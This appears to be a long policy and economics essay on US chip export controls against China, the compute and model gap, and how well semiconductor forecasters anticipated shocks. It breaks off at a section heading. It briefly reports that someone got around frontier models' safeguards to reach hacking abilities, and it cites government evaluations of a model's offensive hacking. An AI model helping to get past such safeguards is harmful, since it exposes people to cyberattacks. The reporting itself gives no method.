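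*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article about the AI race, cites a review of historical studies that found no "substantial evidence" that CoCom's controls had much effect on Soviet technology. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because CoCom began work before either side had a commercial computer industry, so historians have no period without controls for comparison. The effect on the rest of the world is easier to judge. Western progress continued without the Soviet bloc, which was neither a leader in computing nor a large customer.

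### Minimum prices for memory

In 1986, the United States used a chip agreement to restrict trade with Japan, an ally that was ahead of it in memory chips. Japan's government promised to stop its chipmakers from selling memory below cost, and the US Commerce Department calculated a minimum price for each company. Japan's trade ministry also pressed the companies to produce less. These measures encouraged companies that had been undercutting one another to stop.

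Price lists collected by the computer scientist John McCallum show that the retail price of a megabyte of memory rose from about $150 in 1987 to about $500 in 1988. The agreement was one cause, but demand was also recovering and Japanese producers were already wary of another glut. American computer makers paid the higher prices, and Japanese memory makers earned large profits that helped fund their next generation of chips. Samsung, a Korean newcomer that the agreement did not cover, could also sell at the higher prices.

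The price of memory had dropped to about $100 by 1990 and $50 by 1991. A fall of 21% a year from $150, Flamm's rate for a three-year node cycle, would have brought it to just under $60 in 1991. Memory prices had caught up with that trend within about four years, and new generations of chips kept arriving on schedule throughout.

### The American controls on China

The United States began by limiting sales to one Chinese company, the telecoms firm Huawei, in May 2019. In October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced AI chips and some chipmaking machines to all of China.

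Del Sozzo and colleagues explain how the rules measure a chip. They use a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

The 2022 US export rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 times 16, or 4,992. Nvidia slowed the A100's connection to other chips and sold the almost identical chip in China as the A800. It later did the same with its H100, which it sold there as the H800.

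In October 2023 the government dropped the condition about connections, so a high score alone was enough to block a sale. It also limited the score per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, a much weaker chip with a score of about 2,370. The policy has since changed direction several times.

| Date | Change in American policy | Best Nvidia AI chip that China could legally buy |
|---|---|---|
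| October 2022 | Limits on fast chips with fast connections | A800, then H800 |
| October 2023 | Limits on fast chips whatever their connections | H20 |
| December 2024 | Tighter limits on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking machines | H20 |
| April 2025 | Halt to H20 sales | Weaker chips only |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | H20 |
| December 2025 | H200 allowed for approved customers, with a 25% fee | H200 |
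| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips in other countries | H200, though Nvidia had stopped shipping it |

The Trump administration lifted the halt on H20 chip exports to China after three months, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. It also abandoned most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the outgoing Biden administration had issued in January 2025. It announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026.

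Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that the best chip available in the United States scored 23.6 times as high as the H20. When the US government allowed sales of the H200 to China, the gap shrank to 3.54 times, the same as under the original 2022 rule. The gap in performance per dollar was smaller: 5.2 times for the H20 and 2.6 times for the H200. A Chinese company with enough money and electricity could therefore make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. The score also leaves out memory speed, which was unusually high in the H20 and made it better at running finished models than its score suggests.

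Permission to sell the H200 to China led to few sales at first. In July 2026 a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that exports there had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then China's government was limiting imports itself, because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company was understood to have an American licence for up to 100,000 chips, but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

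Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of US-licensed chips to China in the third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, or 0.4% of the 20 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) noted that the halt raised doubts about whether the licensing deal between Washington and Beijing would last. Part of China's present shortage of foreign chips is therefore Beijing's own choice rather than an effect of American controls.

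### Gaps in the controls

Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 for long enough to affect AI development in China. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) note in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that the Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for V3 and R1, the models that made it famous. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, more than two years after the first controls, but the H800s it used had been legal when Nvidia sold them.

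Chinese companies stockpiled chips before new rules took effect, and the country's chipmakers stockpiled manufacturing equipment. AI chips stay useful for several years, so a stockpile from 2023 could still hide much of the effect of the controls in 2025. Huawei also used intermediaries to get many AI processors from TSMC, perhaps two million or more, before TSMC cut off the supply in late 2024. Some of the chips that appeared to be made in China therefore came from Taiwan.

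Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had also brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as their middle estimate. The range is wide because successful smugglers leave few records. American lawmakers are now asking whether officials mishandled an investigation into chip diversion through Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

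A Chinese company could use restricted chips without importing them by renting them in a Malaysian data centre, which was simpler than smuggling. The latest rule took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, said it would keep companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing limits (BIS, 2026; ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026).

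Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the site will provide Chinese-owned companies with computing power above a total score of 12 million. About 760 Nvidia H200s or 215 B300s would reach that limit, while the largest AI developers use hundreds of thousands of chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. It is too early to see any effect, but this rule could matter more than several earlier ones because it covers computing power that Chinese companies were already using.

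### How much computing power China has

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 large AI computer systems. In March 2025, the United States had about 75% of these systems' total performance and China had 15%, a ratio of five to one. The data cover only 10–20% of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners may be less open about what they have. The systems are also counted by location, so China's share leaves out what Chinese companies rent abroad. Abiri cites an estimate that the American advantage is about ten to one.

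Both the controls and a difference in investment contribute to the gap. Private investors put $109 billion into American AI companies in 2024 and $9.3 billion into Chinese ones, according to figures in Abiri's article. American companies would have bought far more chips than Chinese ones even without the controls.

American limits on the chips China can import give Huawei more customers, but limits on its access to chipmaking machines and foreign factories make it harder for Huawei to serve them. So far the second effect seems to be stronger. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2% in 2027. Even with that decline, Huawei's capacity would grow by about 60% a year if Nvidia's grew 2.5-fold a year.

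ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024), a report from a Washington think tank, judged that China was about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors and also trailed in memory and chipmaking equipment. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has made fairly advanced processors on older machines, but reportedly with many defective chips, according to the textbook chapter *High Technology Competition*. China may be catching up faster in memory. Its companies already make an older type of high-bandwidth memory and planned to ship a newer one by 2026.

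China was trying to build its own chip industry long before the 2022 export controls. In May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion chip fund, its third round of state investment in a decade, according to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*. The controls probably made the effort larger and more urgent, but some of the new factories would have existed without them.

### How far behind China's models are

China's best models have stayed much closer to the frontier than its chips have. Abiri reports that on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two anonymous answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 over about a year.

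These figures understate the gap, because once the best models answer nearly everything on a test correctly, a better model has little room to score higher. Tests of hacking, which are harder, show a much larger gap than chat tests do. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that on 41 tasks that involved attacking flaws in a web browser component, Kimi K3 never ran its own code, the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so on about 20. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. However, hacking is only one skill, and the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards.

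Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. That is roughly the lag one would expect for a country with a fifth or a tenth of the computing power, if one multiplies the number of doublings it is behind by the time each doubling takes.

The time lag caused by a compute gap depends on how quickly effective compute doubles. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year while training compute grows fivefold, effective compute grows 15-fold and doubles about every three months. A fivefold compute gap then amounts to a lag of about seven months, and a tenfold gap to about ten. This assumes that Chinese labs know the same methods as American ones and spend a similar share of their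 compute on training. The first assumption is plausible, since researchers publish many of their methods and change jobs often.

A short lag therefore doesn't prove that the controls failed. Suppose that without them China would have had a third of America's computing power instead of a fifth. The expected lag would then have been about five months instead of seven. That two-month difference is too small to detect because release dates vary by more than that.

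### Did the controls change what Chinese researchers work on?

Jin and colleagues looked for a change in direction around four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022 and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They used records from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, to count forks, which are copies that programmers make of a project to use or change it. They compared projects related to large language models with other projects for five weeks around each event.

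After the events, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project in the group the study associated with China and by 0.012 in the American group. The difference of 0.131 is about one additional fork per project every eight weeks. The study also found more Chinese research on efficiency after 2022, including ways to shrink models, run them faster and adapt them with fewer resources.

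Jin and colleagues describe these results as associations, and their method of identifying each programmer's country is one reason for caution. They used the time of day, assigning anything before 6 p.m. to China and the rest to the United States. If the times are in UTC, as in GitHub's public records, the Chinese group includes the whole European and Indian working day and American mornings. It also covers 18 of the 24 hours, so an equal rise in forks at every hour would look three times as large in China. The actual difference was twelvefold, so the unequal hours can't fully explain it, but the group still doesn't reliably represent programmers in China.

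DeepSeek released V3 on December 26, 2024, within five weeks of that month's export rule, and a popular new Chinese model could easily have led Chinese programmers to copy more code even without the rule. The CHIPS Act mainly subsidized American factories, so it is an odd example of a restriction on China. For research papers, the study compares numbers of papers, not the share of each country's papers that deal with efficiency. China's total output of AI papers was growing quickly, so its work on efficiency would probably have grown even if nobody had changed direction. Efficient methods also save money, which gives researchers everywhere a reason to look for them.

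An older rule provides better evidence of cause. In 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of goods that the Chinese military might use. Officials had drafted a list of 77 product categories and then removed 18. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only those removed from the list.

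Imports of the restricted products from the United States fell to about 90% below their earlier average. The affected firms could not fully replace them with imports from other countries, so their total imports of these products fell by 55%. They then spent 49% more on research and applied for 41% more patents. Their Chinese suppliers more than quadrupled their patent applications related to the restricted products.

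This design is much stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison, but officials did not remove the 18 products at random. They considered the products' military use, how much the United States exported and whether other countries sold them, so the two groups of firms may have differed from the start. Patents also measure effort better than success, because a firm could file dozens of patents on a substitute that never works as well as the import. The 2007 rule included some semiconductors, but few of the products were as hard to replace as a modern AI chip or the machines that make it.

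Economists disagree about whether Chinese firms patented more or less after the United States put them on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Firms that had worked with American partners seem to have suffered most. This suggests that restricting what firms can buy may encourage research, while restricting collaboration damages it.

### What thirty chip companies can show

Abiri also cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies as evidence that controls don't preserve a lead. According to the article, the affected companies did more research and filed more patents, which suggests that the controls made them more competitive. The study appears just after a passage on how Chinese companies adapted, so a reader could easily assume that the thirty companies were Chinese.

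CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined whether the controls had hurt the sellers, using the companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which are American or from allied countries. Its author, Andreas Schumacher, used the companies' calls with investors to identify those the controls had affected, then compared their spending in the two years before and after the controls.

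| Controls | Growth in research spending, affected firms | Growth in research spending, other firms | Growth in patent filings, affected and other firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei restrictions, 2019 | about 30% | about 30% | 21% and 12% |
| Controls on China, 2022 | 68% | 27% | no data yet |

The controls are an unlikely cause of the 68% figure. The 2022 rules covered chips for AI data centres, so the affected companies were mostly those that sold AI chips or the equipment to make them. Demand for these companies' products soared after ChatGPT appeared, seven weeks after the rules. Schumacher gives this as a possible explanation. The index also used its September 2024 membership, from after the boom had begun, which favours companies that did well.

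The patent evidence is weaker than Abiri's summary implies. Patent offices publish applications about 18 months after companies file them, so the study had no patent results for the 2022 controls. Its introduction nevertheless claims higher patent filings for the companies affected by those controls. The study does support the modest conclusion that, over two years, losing some Chinese sales did not visibly reduce research at the leading Western chip companies. It contains no evidence about innovation in China.

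### Slower, or more self-reliant?

Supporters of export controls think the restrictions slow China by limiting its computing power. Critics think the restrictions push China to use chips more efficiently and make its own. Liu and colleagues found both effects in the same firms, which lost most of their imports and then did more research. The two effects can occur over different periods.

Suppose China's stock of AI computing power would triple every year without export controls. The controls set it back by one year of growth at the start, leaving it with a third of what it would have had. They also lead China to build a larger chip industry, so its stock then grows 3.5-fold a year. China would take about seven years to catch up with its old path, and after that it would have more computing power than it would have had without the controls.

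The evidence so far fits the early part of that account better than the later part. Chinese labs say they are short of chips, and Huawei is forecast to fall further behind Nvidia until at least 2027. Efficiency gains have helped, but labs that use chips more efficiently still benefit from having more of them. The critics will be right about the long run only if China's chip production starts growing faster than it would have without the controls, and nobody has shown that yet. Del Sozzo and colleagues expect this to happen eventually, citing Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery during the industrial revolution, which failed to stop the technology from spreading to Europe and the United States.

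China also differs from the Soviet Union in ways that could help it. *High Technology Competition* notes that American chip companies have earned 30–40% of their revenue from Chinese customers, whereas Soviet technology developed separately. Chinese engineers have worked with the best foreign equipment for decades, and Chinese companies compete with one another for a huge market. But these ties also make a sudden break more damaging, as it was for the blacklisted firms that lost American partners.

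Export controls have probably had little effect on the worldwide pace of computing and AI. AI chips have been scarce for most of this period, so other customers bought many of the chips that China couldn't. The controls mainly affected the distribution of computing power rather than the total, and the leading labs are in the United States, which gained. Chinese researchers have also published many of their efficient methods, which anyone can use. The controls did have financial costs. Two separate supply chains are more expensive than one, and Abiri cites a forecast that the halt to H20 sales would cost Nvidia $8 billion in one quarter. That loss is small for a company whose four largest customers spend more than $720 billion a year.

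A forecast of when the first lab anywhere will reach some capability should therefore give the controls little weight. They matter more for when the first Chinese lab will reach it, and for how long the first lab will be the only one that has it. If a Chinese company took the lead, the controls could also matter more for when the first lab gets there. Other countries can restrict exports too, as China did when it banned helium exports in July 2026.

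### Nineteen days without two models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models themselves. In a letter, it required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable and Mythos, the company's two most advanced models. The requirement also covered foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

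Woodward and Rogoyski describe the events using legal and press accounts. Someone had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, which gave users access to dangerous hacking abilities. On June 26, a second letter allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos, the more specialized model. Fable returned to international users on July 1 with stronger safeguards. According to legal commentators, this was the first time the government had used export controls to limit access to a running model.

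This shock cut off access to models but had little effect on research. Anthropic still had its models, its chips and nearly all of its staff. The exemption for foreign employees suggests that some researchers may have lost access to Mythos for two weeks, which would have slowed their work a little. But even if all research at the company had stopped for the full 19 days, it would have fallen less than three weeks behind. Machines that normally served customers were also free for other uses.

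When Fable was withdrawn, it stopped in the middle of tasks at companies that had built it into their daily work, and their contracts usually gave them no compensation. Many could switch to another company's model, though probably a weaker one. Anthropic shows no sign of lasting commercial damage, and its revenue grew by 144% in the quarter that included almost all of the withdrawal.

A lab usually has a new AI capability only shortly before other people can use it. An order like this one can delay that wider use by weeks or months without changing when the lab has the capability. The delay matters for forecasts of AI's effects on jobs or economic growth, which depend mainly on when people outside the lab can use the capability. Forecasts of research progress inside the labs depend on when the lab has it.

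The order may have larger effects through other governments' reactions. France's president said publicly that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation, where Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems because the United States could deny them GPS in a crisis. Few countries could afford to do the same with frontier AI, since the cost of training a leading model has been rising by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. Running open models on domestic computers would be cheaper, but the best open models are Chinese, and Beijing could restrict future ones too.

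## How well did forecasters anticipate shocks and their effects?

Professional forecasters have usually missed the start of downturns in chip sales, where the forecasting record is longest. Several times they then overestimated how far sales would fall and underestimated the recovery. Forecasts can be judged separately on whether a shock will happen, how large it will be, how long it will last, and how it will affect technical progress.

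Most of the forecasts below come from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS). WSTS collects sales figures from chip companies worldwide and publishes a forecast twice a year.

### From growth of 22% to a fall of 32%

In the autumn of 2000, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) forecast that chip sales would grow about 22%, from $205 billion in 2000 to $249 billion in 2001, and reach $319 billion in 2003. Wilfred Corrigan, the chip executive who presented the forecast, also expected milder booms and busts because chips were going into more kinds of products and selling in more countries (CIOL, 2000). In February 2001, the SIA's president, George Scalise, said growth could slip to 10%, with a rebound late in the second quarter (Los Angeles Times, 2001).

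By June 2001, the SIA expected chip sales to fall 14% that year. The Register's *Chip sales to fall 14% in 2001* (2001) listed three other forecasts, which predicted falls of 12% to 17%. Although the forecasts were close to one another, sales fell nearly twice as much as the most pessimistic one predicted. In October, WSTS revised its forecast to a fall of 32%, according to The Register's *World chip sales down 32% during 2001* (2001). That was correct, but three quarters of the year had already passed. Sales for the year were $139 billion, according to Vision Systems Design's *SIA reports $139 billion in sales for 2001 global chip market* (2002).

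The September 11 attacks can explain only a small part of the forecast error. WSTS said that the second quarter had already been worse than it expected and that the third would also be bad.

The SIA was just as wrong about the recovery. In June 2001 it forecast growth of 20.5% in 2002 and sales of $283 billion by 2004. Sales grew by 1.3% in 2002 and reached about $213 billion in 2004, a quarter less than the forecast. By October 2002 forecasters had become too pessimistic. WSTS did not expect sales to pass their 2000 peak even in 2005, according to Vision Systems Design (2002), but sales passed it in 2004.

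The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) overestimated how much the Iraq war would hurt chip sales. In June 2003 it cut its forecast for that year's sales growth from 19.8% to 10.1%, citing the war and slow corporate spending (Vision Systems Design, *SIA revises market outlook*, 2003). Sales grew by about 18%, much closer to the original forecast.

### Too gloomy in 2009

In May 2008 WSTS expected chip sales to grow by 5.8% in 2009, according to Internet News' *Chip Industry Leaders See Shrinking Market Ahead* (2008). In November, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, WSTS (2008) changed its forecast to a fall of 2.2%. It still assumed a "challenging, yet generally healthy world economy". The SIA forecast a fall of 5.6%. Scalise argued that there were few similarities with 2001, because customers weren't holding large stocks of unused chips, according to Digital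 TV News' *SIA Forecast* (2008).

Orders then collapsed over the winter. In June 2009 WSTS (2009) forecast a 21.6% fall in sales for the year, and IEEE Spectrum's *Semicon Industry Group Sees Hope After 2009* (2009) reported a new SIA forecast that was almost the same. Sales actually fell 9%, according to SIA's *Global Chip Sales Decline In 2009* (2010). The SIA's mid-2009 forecast missed by 12 percentage points, compared with about three for its November forecast, even though it had half a year of extra data.

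Gartner, which counts sales slightly differently, made the same mistake. In early 2009 it forecast that semiconductor revenue would fall 24.1% that year. In May it revised the fall to about 22%, but its analyst Bryan Lewis thought most of the improvement came from customers restocking after letting their supplies run too low, not from real demand, according to AFP's *Semiconductor revenue to fall 22 pct in 2009* (2009). By August Gartner was forecasting a 17.1% fall, according to Digital TV News' *Gartner Says Worldwide Semiconductor Revenue on Pace to Decline 17 Percent* (2009). Its final count showed a fall of 10.5%, according to domain-b's *Global semiconductor sales fell 10.5 in 2009* (2010).

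Lewis was probably right about customers' inventories, but they were a reason for more optimism, because customers who had run them down would soon have to order more.

Forecasters missed the recovery by even more. In November 2009 WSTS (2009) expected sales to grow 12.2% in 2010, and in February 2010 the SIA expected 10.2%, according to CIOL (2010). WSTS (2010) raised its forecast to 28.6% in June. Sales grew 31.8%, to $298 billion, according to SIA's *Global Semiconductor Sales Hit Record $298.3 Billion in 2010* (2011).

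After the winter of 2008–09, forecasters became much too pessimistic about total chip sales in 2010. In November 2008, WSTS expected sales of $273 billion, which was 8% too low. By June 2009, it expected $209 billion, which was 30% too low. Sales of chipmaking equipment were even harder to predict. In *Worldwide semiconductor industry capital spending will decline by 47.9 percent* (2010), Gartner expected equipment spending to grow by 38% in 2010. Equipment sales grew by 148%, according to the equipment makers' association, SEMI (2011).

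### The pandemic and the glut

WSTS made its best forecast for 2020 before the pandemic. In December 2019 it expected chip sales to grow by 5.9%, and it cut this to 3.3% in June, as The Elec (2020) reported. Gartner (2020) had made a larger cut in April, from growth of 12.5% to a fall of 0.9%. Sales grew by 6.5%, according to Digital TV News' *Global semiconductor sales up 6.5% in 2020* (2021). The December forecast was close partly by luck, because WSTS hadn't foreseen that people stuck at home would buy laptops while carmakers cancelled their orders, and these two changes happened to offset each other.

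In March 2020 the research firm IDC put the chance of a significant fall in chip revenue that year at nearly 80%, according to Digital TV News' *COVID-19 to have significant effect on the semiconductor market* (2020). Forecasts that state a probability are easier to judge fairly. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. The fall didn't happen, so IDC scored about 0.8², or 0.64, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. But one bad score doesn't prove that 80% was unreasonable, since an event with an 80% chance should fail to happen one time in five.

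Forecasters also missed the boom that followed and then the glut. In December 2020 WSTS (2020) expected growth of 8.4% in 2021, but the market grew 26.2%. In June 2022 WSTS (2022) expected growth of 5.1% in 2023, and in August WSTS (2022) lowered that only to 4.6%, although the market had already turned. Hutcheson (2022), in *2023 Forecast, When Forecasting fails*, dated the change from tight supply to saturation to June 2022. He admitted that many people had noticed the signs but few had acted on them, and that his own forecasters were among those who hadn't.

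In November, WSTS (2022) switched to forecasting a 4.1% fall in chip sales for 2023, and the next spring WSTS (2023) forecast a 10.3% fall. Malcolm Penn, a veteran chip analyst, was expecting a 20% fall, according to eeNews Europe's *WSTS lowers global chip market forecast for 2023* (2023). Sales fell by about 8%, from $574 billion in 2022, according to TelecomLead's *Semiconductor market to drop 10.3% to $515 bn* (2023), to about $527 billion in 2023, as the growth rate in WSTS (2024) implies.

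### Do the errors run one way?

The table compares the forecasts with the results. A positive error means the forecast was too optimistic. The SIA made the forecasts dated before October 2001, Gartner made the one from April 2020, and WSTS made the rest, including the forecast for 2024 (WSTS, 2023).

| Year forecast | Date of forecast | Forecast growth | Actual growth | Error (percentage points) |
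|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Autumn 2000 | 22% | −32% | +54 |
| 2001 | February 2001 | 10% | −32% | +42 |
| 2001 | June 2001 | −14% | −32% | +18 |
| 2001 | October 2001 | −32% | −32% | 0 |
| 2002 | June 2001 | 20.5% | 1.3% | +19.2 |
| 2002 | October 2001 | 2.6% | 1.3% | +1.3 |
| 2009 | May 2008 | 5.8% | −9.0% | +14.8 |
| 2009 | November 2008 | −2.2% | −9.0% | +6.8 |
| 2009 | June 2009 | −21.6% | −9.0% | −12.6 |
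| 2009 | November 2009 | −11.5% | −9.0% | −2.5 |
| 2010 | November 2008 | 6.5% | 31.8% | −25.3 |
| 2010 | June 2009 | 7.3% | 31.8% | −24.5 |
| 2010 | November 2009 | 12.2% | 31.8% | −19.6 |
| 2010 | June 2010 | 28.6% | 31.8% | −3.2 |
| 2020 | December 2019 | 5.9% | 6.5% | −0.6 |
| 2020 | April 2020 | −0.9% | 6.5% | −7.4 |
| 2020 | June 2020 | 3.3% | 6.5% | −3.2 |
| 2021 | December 2020 | 8.4% | 26.2% | −17.8 |
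| 2023 | June 2022 | 5.1% | −8.2% | +13.3 |
| 2023 | November 2022 | −4.1% | −8.2% | +4.1 |
| 2023 | Spring 2023 | −10.3% | −8.2% | −2.1 |
| 2024 | November 2023 | 13.1% | 19.7% | −6.6 |

For each of the eight years, the table includes a forecast made in the last three months of the previous year. These forecasts missed by an average of 14 points, but in both directions, so the average forecast was only about three points too optimistic. Without 2001, the average forecast would have been about five points too pessimistic. Chip forecasters therefore have no consistent bias that a user could subtract.

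Forecasters seem to assume that the next year will be much like the last few months, which makes them too optimistic at the end of a boom and too pessimistic at the bottom of a slump. They also change their minds slowly. If they used all the available information at once, the direction of one revision wouldn't help predict the direction of the next. But WSTS raised its 2010 forecast three times in a row, and forecasts for 2001 fell three times in a row. The overreactions of 2009 and 2020 don't fit this pattern, perhaps because forecasters feel freer to make large changes during a world crisis.

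The largest miss came from AI companies' demand, which sharply raised memory prices, rather than from an outside shock. In the autumn of 2025, WSTS forecast that the global semiconductor market would grow just over 25% in 2026, to $975 billion. WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026* (2026) raised the growth forecast to 90%, and WSTS raised it to about 108% in August. On December 1 it forecast 126.6%, or $1.8 trillion, according to 凤凰网's *WSTS预测：2026年全球半导体市场规模达1.8万亿美元，2027年冲击2.6万亿美元* (2026). TechInsights began the year with almost the same forecast as WSTS and had raised it only to 67% by June, according to its *CPL Biweekly Update* (2026).

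This evidence probably makes chip forecasters look less accurate than they are. The table covers only years during or just after an upheaval, and roughly correct forecasts seldom get their own articles. For example, WSTS's October 2001 forecast is rarely remembered, though it predicted the next year's growth to within about a percentage point during the industry's worst slump up to then.

### How economists do with recessions

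A fairer test includes uneventful years. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared forecasts with results for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. It counted 153 recessions, defined as years in which a country's output fell. The average private forecast had predicted only five of them by April of the year before. Economists were still missing 69 in April of the recession year and 35 that October.

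Economists rarely predicted recessions that didn't happen. By the previous April, they had wrongly forecast a recession for only 8 of the 1,153 years without one. They also underestimated growth in boom years, and their forecasts were still about 1.5 percentage points too low in December of those years. An and colleagues conclude that economists are reluctant to forecast growth far from normal in either direction, although they can't tell whether the main reason is a lack of information or a fear of looking foolish. Forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) were no better than private ones.

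The economist Andrew Brigden found that since 1988 the IMF had predicted fewer than a quarter of downturns even by the spring of the year in which they happened (reported by BNN Bloomberg, 2019). An and colleagues found that it had predicted about half by then, but their sample leaves out many small countries, which may be harder to forecast.

Someone who knew only how common recessions are would have predicted them a year ahead slightly better than the economists did. The economists' April forecasts were wrong in 156 of 1,306 cases if each is read as a firm yes or no, for an average Brier score of 0.119. Giving a 12% chance of recession every time would have scored 0.103. The comparison is a little unfair, because the economists were forecasting growth, not giving probabilities, and nobody knew the exact frequency in advance. But it suggests a forecaster of AI or chips gains little by waiting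 for economists to predict the next recession.

### When will the shortage end?

After the 2011 floods in Thailand, industry commentators expected the hard-drive market to recover in three months to a year. Backblaze's cost per gigabyte took two years to return to its pre-flood level, and the company wrote that nobody had guessed it would take so long.

The research firm IHS did much better, though it made its forecast eight months after the floods. It expected shipments to recover by the third quarter of 2012, and they did. It also expected the average price of a drive to stay above its pre-flood level until 2014, according to Evertiq's *HDD prices not to return to pre-flood levels until 2014* (2012). IHS pointed to two mergers that had given the largest makers more power over prices, and to contracts that computer companies were signing at about 20% above the old price. Backblaze's cost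 per gigabyte returned to its pre-flood level in September 2013, but this is consistent with the IHS forecast. Drives were getting larger, so the price per gigabyte would recover before the price per drive.

Gwern Branwen went further and published dated predictions in *Slowing Moore's Law*. He started from the August 2012 price of $150 for a three-terabyte drive and expected prices to halve every year, which he took to be the normal rate, with no catch-up. The actual prices below come from the storage per dollar that he later recorded.

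| Date | Branwen's prediction | Actual price of three terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | $113 | $134 |
| August 2013 | $75 | $129 |
| March 2014 | $56 | $100 |
| August 2014 | $38 | $91 |

By the last date the price was 2.4 times the prediction. Most of this error came from the trend he used, not from his view of the floods. Backblaze's costs had been falling by about 30% a year before the disaster, not the 50% he assumed. At 30% a year, his method would have predicted about $74 for August 2014, and the actual price was 24% higher than that. He may therefore have been right that there would be no catch-up.

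In the chip shortage of 2020–23, some forecasters erred in the other direction. In September 2021 Lisa Su, the head of the chip company AMD, expected the shortage to ease in the second half of 2022. In April 2022 Pat Gelsinger, then the head of Intel, moved his estimate of when it would end from 2023 to 2024, because chipmakers were now short of equipment as well. By Hutcheson's dating, the market as a whole was saturated in June 2022. Su was right overall, but Gelsinger was closer for carmakers, some of whom were still waiting for chips in 2023. The end was hard to predict partly because it depended on when customers would stop over-ordering.

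Kornbluth expected the first months of this year's helium shortage to be the worst. That looks wrong for spot prices, which were higher in October than in March. TSMC's June forecast of no significant effect has been right so far.

### Export controls

Forecasts of the damage from American export controls have often been too high, at least in the short run. In August 2022 Nvidia warned that new licence rules might cost it $400 million of Chinese sales in one quarter. In November it reported that sales of other products to China had largely made up for the loss.

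The export controls of October 2022 prompted more dramatic predictions. A widely shared social media thread claimed that Chinese chipmaking had been wiped out overnight, yet SMIC had record revenue in 2024. Hutcheson's team, writing just after the rules appeared, expected worldwide sales of chipmaking equipment to fall 14% in 2023, for several reasons besides the controls. In September 2023, SEMI's *2024 Global Fab Equipment Spending Recovery Expected After 2023 Slowdown* (2023) still forecast a 15% fall in spending on fab equipment, though it said the decline was proving shallower than expected. By SEMI's later count, total equipment sales fell only about 1%, because Chinese companies bought 29% more. Many were stocking up in case the rules became stricter.

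The pessimists may still prove partly right once those stockpiles run out, but predictions made in the first month of the controls implied a much quicker effect.

### Technical progress and compute

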